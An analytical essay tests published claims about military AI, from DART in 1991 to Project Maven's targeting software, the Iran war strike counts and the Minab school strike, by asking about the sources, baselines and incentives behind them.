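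Self-interest probably did more to keep the story circulating than to change its wording. People arguing for AI funding, or writing a textbook chapter about what AI can do, look for striking examples. The claim that DART helped some planners find late units more quickly is better supported, but few of them would choose it over the claim that DART had repaid thirty years of research. Salisbury was writing about over-promising and did not need DART as a striking example of success.

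Two magazine articles from 1991 might show what Reis said and whether he was talking about money, if either quotes him on DART. Roland and Shiman cite both for their description of the software. *Strategic Computing in Action: DART* appeared in the June issue of *IEEE Expert*, and Sheila Galatowitsch's *DARPA: Turning Ideas into Products* appeared in the July issue of *Defense Electronics*, both within five months of the ceasefire and around the end of Reis's time as director.

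## Claims about military AI from Project Maven to the Iran war, 2017-2026

Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for finding and managing targets, now has a reputation like DART's in the 1990s, but on a much larger scale. Its supporters say that about 20 people using it matched a targeting staff of some 2,000, and that it lets a staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. They also say it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. The military clearly relies on Maven, but the published claims don't describe the baseline in enough detail to show how much Maven added. US forces hit a school on that first day in Iran, and by late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry into the strike.

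### Five questions from the earlier cases

The history of DART, Patriot and the 1980s projects suggests five questions to ask about any such claim:

1. Who first said it, and in what document? Victor Reis's remark about DART survives only second-hand, and later writers dropped the doubts.
2. Which part of the system was AI? The wartime DART was mostly a database, a set of charts and an older simulation.
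3. What is the baseline? Nobody published an estimate of what the Gulf lift would have cost without DART.
4. Does the number count speed, output or results? The Navy's FRESH found replacement ships quickly but sometimes had the wrong equipment list for them.
5. Who could check it, and who gained from it? Reporters and auditors could examine Patriot's record, while most of the specialists who understood DART worked in the field that benefited from its fame.

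A claim can do badly on all five and still be true, but people then have little reason to believe a precise number.

### What Maven does, and how much of it is AI

By the 2010s American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to review some of it. According to Lawfare, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever the model detected a particular kind of object. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industrial partner.

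People use "Maven" for both the programme, which includes image-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System, the software staffs see on their screens. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the software. Image-recognition models examine satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst reviews the label. A user can then select the target and compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software ranks the options, and the user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version.

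The image recognition is certainly AI, but much of the rest, such as combining databases on one map and passing a request up the chain of command, is ordinary software that could save a lot of time by itself. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that rough estimate is right, halving the time spent gathering data would give them about 17 times as long for analysis, even without image recognition. DART also got much of its speed from putting everything on one machine.

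Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on, since Maven could already combine data and assess damage without it. The article cites the journalist Shashank Joshi, who says Claude helps coordinate Maven's other parts and doesn't recommend targets directly. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that the government told a court the Pentagon had also used Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, in Project Maven against Iran. A claim about what "AI" did in this war could therefore refer to an image-recognition model, Claude, Grok or the whole of Maven.

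### Twenty people and two thousand

The staffing claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding and identifying targets, checking that they were lawful, and assigning them to units, which in the later stages fired live rounds at practice targets. Probasco writes that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq War, which was "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history" and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

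Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched one development exercise, and received Maven data from the corps under a formal agreement. That access was good, and the methods were reasonable for studying how the corps and its contractors built the software, which was the study's subject. But none of the study's 29 endnotes supports the staffing comparison, so a reader can't tell whether it came from the corps's data, an interview or the researchers' own count.

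Probasco also doesn't specify what the corps matched. It could have been the number of targets handled in a day, or the time between spotting a target and firing at it. The Iraq cell faced a real enemy who could hide, move and shoot back, which practice targets rarely do.

The two staff counts may not cover the same jobs either. "Benefitted from" is a loose phrase, so the 2,000 may include people who collected intelligence for the cell without choosing targets. The 20 apparently exclude the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the programmers at the 21 or more companies that contributed to Maven. If only 200 of the 2,000 did the work that the 20 later did, the gain would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold, though still remarkable.

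An officer who hears that 20 people can replace 2,000 should ask how many of their targets were correct, because a smaller staff is only an advantage if it picks the right ones. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and they don't cover analysts who review the software's suggestions, who may do better than either would alone.

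The corps and Palantir both gained from the comparison. Probasco also had a case to make, that the Pentagon should repeat what the corps had done. But Probasco included unfavorable evidence in the study, quoting a soldier's crude early verdict that the technology didn't work and reporting that operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. General Erik Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged the team by how efficiently it handled targets rather than by whether it finished software on schedule. That was sensible, and it suggests that the corps has measurements that could support or correct the claim.

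Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but it is very little time to find out whether a building has changed its use.

### Planning a war with a tenth of the staff

The closest current counterpart to the DART story is a claim about planning. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said on a podcast that a staff using Maven needed only a tenth as many people to plan an operation as large as the Iraq War. He added that it had improved since then. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, took the remark from The Economist, so it has been relayed several times, as Reis's was. But this claim has a named speaker, and anyone who finds the podcast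 can check his words.

A tenth of 2,000 is 200, not 20, but the two claims don't have to agree, because planning a whole operation is a different job from hitting individual targets that may soon move. They are easy to confuse, though, and doing so could make the planning claim ten times stronger. They also aren't independent evidence for each other, because Probasco thanks O'Callaghan for several interviews and both claims describe the work of the same corps.

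It is also unclear what O'Callaghan was comparing Maven with. "An operation on the scale of the Iraq War" could mean the original invasion plan or the plans that staffs produced each day during the fighting. The comparison also depends on how many people are counted as planners and how often their commanders made them start again. BBN claimed a much smaller improvement for DART, a cut from three days to one for a routine analysis.

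The Pentagon could test O'Callaghan's claim fairly cheaply by giving two similar staffs the same fictional crisis, having one use Maven and the other use the older tools, and recording how many people and hours each needed. Experienced officers could then judge the plans without knowing which staff had written them. Hvylya mentions a "recently disclosed classified study" of Maven's effect on planning. If that study included such a comparison, O'Callaghan may have much better evidence than the public does.

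Other planning claims are even vaguer. The Washington Post, in a story Hvylya also retold, quoted a source who said that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI could do hours or days of a planner's work in seconds. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times faster. CSIS doesn't explain how either gain was measured, or whether the measured time ended when the software suggested a target or when a person finished checking it.

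### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Vision of Humanity, citing US Central Command, reports that 1,000 targets were struck on the opening day. The link between that number and AI came largely from press reports. In early March, the Washington Post reported that the military had used its most advanced AI ever to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. In April, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir had both declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, but considered it safe to assume that Maven had been central to the pace of the strikes. The Decoder, a technology news site, later wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

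| Source | What AI contributed |
|---|---|
| Al-Monitor | Maven probably played a central role in the pace of the strikes |
| Hvylya, citing the Washington Post | Maven, with Claude, suggested and ranked targets and made the pace possible |
| The Decoder | Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets |
| CSIS | Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before |

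These claims are different because planners could have used Maven to organise strikes on 1,000 targets that human analysts had found years earlier, without Claude suggesting any of them. Defense One's account of Claude as a coordinating tool also conflicts with The Decoder's version. The two outlets may have had different sources inside the government, but it looks more likely that people retelling the story changed the number of targets struck into the number of targets suggested.

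CSIS is the only one of the four to give a baseline. "Tenfold" implies that US forces could previously have struck about 100 targets in a day. CSIS doesn't say which war that baseline comes from or give a source for the comparison. It may have borrowed the figure from the tenfold gain in targeting speed in Manson's book, but choosing targets ten times faster doesn't by itself allow a force to hit ten times as many. The number it can hit also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has within range and how long it has had to prepare.

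The opening day is a poor test of Maven because a staff can spend months preparing the first day's list, so it has much less need to work quickly. The following weeks are more informative because planners had to find new targets and assess damage while the fighting continued. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Excluding the 1,000 on the first day, the average was about 324 a day, roughly a third as many. That is still a fast pace to keep up for over a month, and it would be a better figure for Maven's supporters to use.

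All these numbers, including the 13,000 targets, measure output rather than success in the war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and no targeting software can choose a country's war aims, so the continued attacks don't mean that Maven failed.

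Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg TV that people would remember the Iran war as the first large combat operation that AI had made "substantially more productive" (*The First AI-Driven War?*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Sankar knows far more about Maven than most outside analysts do, but his company sells it and gains when people credit AI.

Al-Monitor includes the school among the first day's 1,000 targets. In such a total, a strike on a school counts the same as a strike on a missile launcher.

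### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

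The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military base. A fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Chinese news site Ifeng, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relays American press reports of what Pentagon investigators found. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as military.

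#### What officials said about AI

Officials' accounts of AI's role changed over the year. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing said humans were at fault, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relayed a New York Times report that the military's inquiry would probably blame old data. In September, officials who knew the inquiry's findings gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes, which *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Ifeng relayed reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Bloomberg also reported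 that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Analysts failed to get a correction into the right database, Maven passed on the old record, and some officers assumed Maven would have caught such a problem. It remains unclear whether any AI model made an error. If Maven only retrieved the site from a database and listed it, its "recommendation" may not have involved AI.

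According to Ifeng, Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. In an earlier BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, Palantir's Louis Mosley called Maven "a support tool" and said that military customers decide who makes which decision.

That is a fair way to divide legal responsibility, and a software company can't inspect every building in Iran. But if officers at Central Command believed that Maven checked for outdated records and it didn't, somebody failed to explain the product to them. Probasco watched company engineers teach soldiers to use Maven during exercises, so Palantir has people who could explain it.

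Claude's part in the strike, if any, is also unclear. The model runs on classified military networks through Palantir's software, so Anthropic may not know what Claude did that day. The Pentagon is unlikely to give the company much help, since it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, because Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. But it doesn't show how much the military relied on Maven. An officer who checks recent images before approving a target makes a different kind of decision from one who approves it because it appeared on the list.

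#### Whether AI made such mistakes more likely

US forces made deadly targeting mistakes long before Maven. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. So the Minab strike alone can't show that AI has made targeting less accurate. Showing that would require comparing the rate of mistaken strikes with and without Maven in similar conditions.

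Speed can increase the harm even if that rate stays the same. Suppose one strike in every 1,000 hits a civilian building by mistake. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will make that mistake about once every ten days, while one that strikes 1,000 a day will make it about once a day. To strike at the faster pace without more civilian deaths, a commander would have to cut the error rate by nine-tenths, which would mean spending some of the time AI saves on checking targets.

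Defense One goes further and concludes from the Minab strike that the military was selecting targets faster than its staff could verify the data. The officials' remarks about compressed timelines support this, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The record had been wrong for years, and a slower staff that trusted the same database might have made the same mistake, although more time would have given them a better chance of looking at a recent photograph.

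Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past mistakes often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors. Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian deaths. An image-recognition model might have spotted a football pitch at a supposed naval base if someone had asked for software that compared old records with new pictures. Without studying results, Lewis said, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

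The Pentagon has studied this one strike but not published what it learned. According to Egypt Independent, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the delay was due to further examination, which was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, and O'Connor found on 26 November that this was still the case. The official's explanation is plausible for a delay of a few months. But because of the delay, almost everything the public knows about AI's role comes from anonymous officials, who can choose what to reveal and may want to protect Central Command, the intelligence agencies or Maven.

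### Audits, contracts and budgets

The Pentagon's inspector general has published at least two reports related to Maven, both of which Probasco cites. The 2022 report found that the Maven team had "successfully monitored and managed" its contracts and recommended that the team document its methods better. A January 2023 report examined the security of the unclassified network on which contractors shared data and software. Neither contract management nor network security is evidence that Maven finds the right targets.

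Maven is now a core part of the Pentagon's much larger effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. GAO, which had examined Patriot, reported on that effort in April 2025. According to CSIS, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and wasn't tracking progress towards concrete goals. GAO also found that the services were duplicating one another's work and knew too little about the lessons of earlier experiments.

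Neither Probasco nor CSIS cites a public evaluation of Maven's wartime results comparable to GAO's work on Patriot. But the military does test the software. It hired the company MORSE to evaluate the algorithms as developers changed them, and the accuracy figures Bloomberg published came from the Pentagon. A congressional committee that wanted an independent review could therefore probably build on existing work. It could ask for the test results by type of target and weather, the corps's measurements from Scarlet Dragon, and the classified study of planning.

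Maven's budget grew quickly before the war. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The story of 1,000 targets in a day came later, so it can't have influenced either decision. The staffing claim appeared in August 2024 and could have contributed to the increase, though the official explanation was that military commands wanted the software sooner than expected.

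Probasco used the staffing comparison to argue for policy, writing that the corps's efficiency "should serve as a strong incentive" for further experiments. Probasco also called for clear budget commitments so that companies could plan ahead. Commerce officials used DART similarly in 1994 to argue for federal leadership in AI research.

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. He justified the order as necessary to keep a "data-driven decision advantage", and the passage CSIS quotes doesn't mention Iran or a number of targets. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 to cover Maven and a related system for managing weapons. Adjusted for inflation, that one-year request is nearly as much as DARPA spent on Strategic Computing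 over ten years.

The timing suggests that the war helped Maven's case, and someone probably mentioned the first day's strikes in budget meetings. But Maven already had powerful supporters and a growing number of users, so the Pentagon might have made the same request in peacetime.

### Where the comparison with 1991 fails

DART was a prototype that two commands used for a few months. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the number has since grown to about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. NATO has also bought a version. Even if Palantir is exaggerating, Maven is part of daily work across the US military, as DART never was. Wide use doesn't prove that Maven is useful, since a headquarters may use whatever its superiors have chosen, but it is hard to believe that so many staffs with such different jobs would keep using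 software that didn't help them.

The technology is also far better. Current AI can recognise objects in pictures, read documents in many languages, answer questions about them and carry out long, multi-step tasks. The accuracy data from 2024 may understate what Maven's models can do now. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon study.

A tenfold gain from AI is therefore quite believable for some of Maven's tasks, whereas DART could not plausibly have saved a third of the cost of four months of transport. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, and the Pentagon collects much more than Maxar does. No military would hire that many people, and most of the images show nothing of interest. But even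 a fairly inaccurate model could flag pictures that nobody would otherwise have opened, so the true gain for such work could be larger than tenfold.

The same reasoning gives less support to the claim that US forces can now strike ten times as many targets in a day, because software can't supply the extra aircraft and missiles. The staffing claim is in between, since a large reduction is plausible but a hundredfold one depends heavily on whom Probasco counted.

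Outsiders can also examine individual strikes more easily than in 1991, when they depended largely on television film and visits to craters. The Associated Press reconstructed the Minab attack from video, open sources, human rights reports and interviews, and anyone could buy satellite images that showed the football pitch. None of this material shows what was on the screen when an officer at Central Command approved the target, or how long the officer looked at it.
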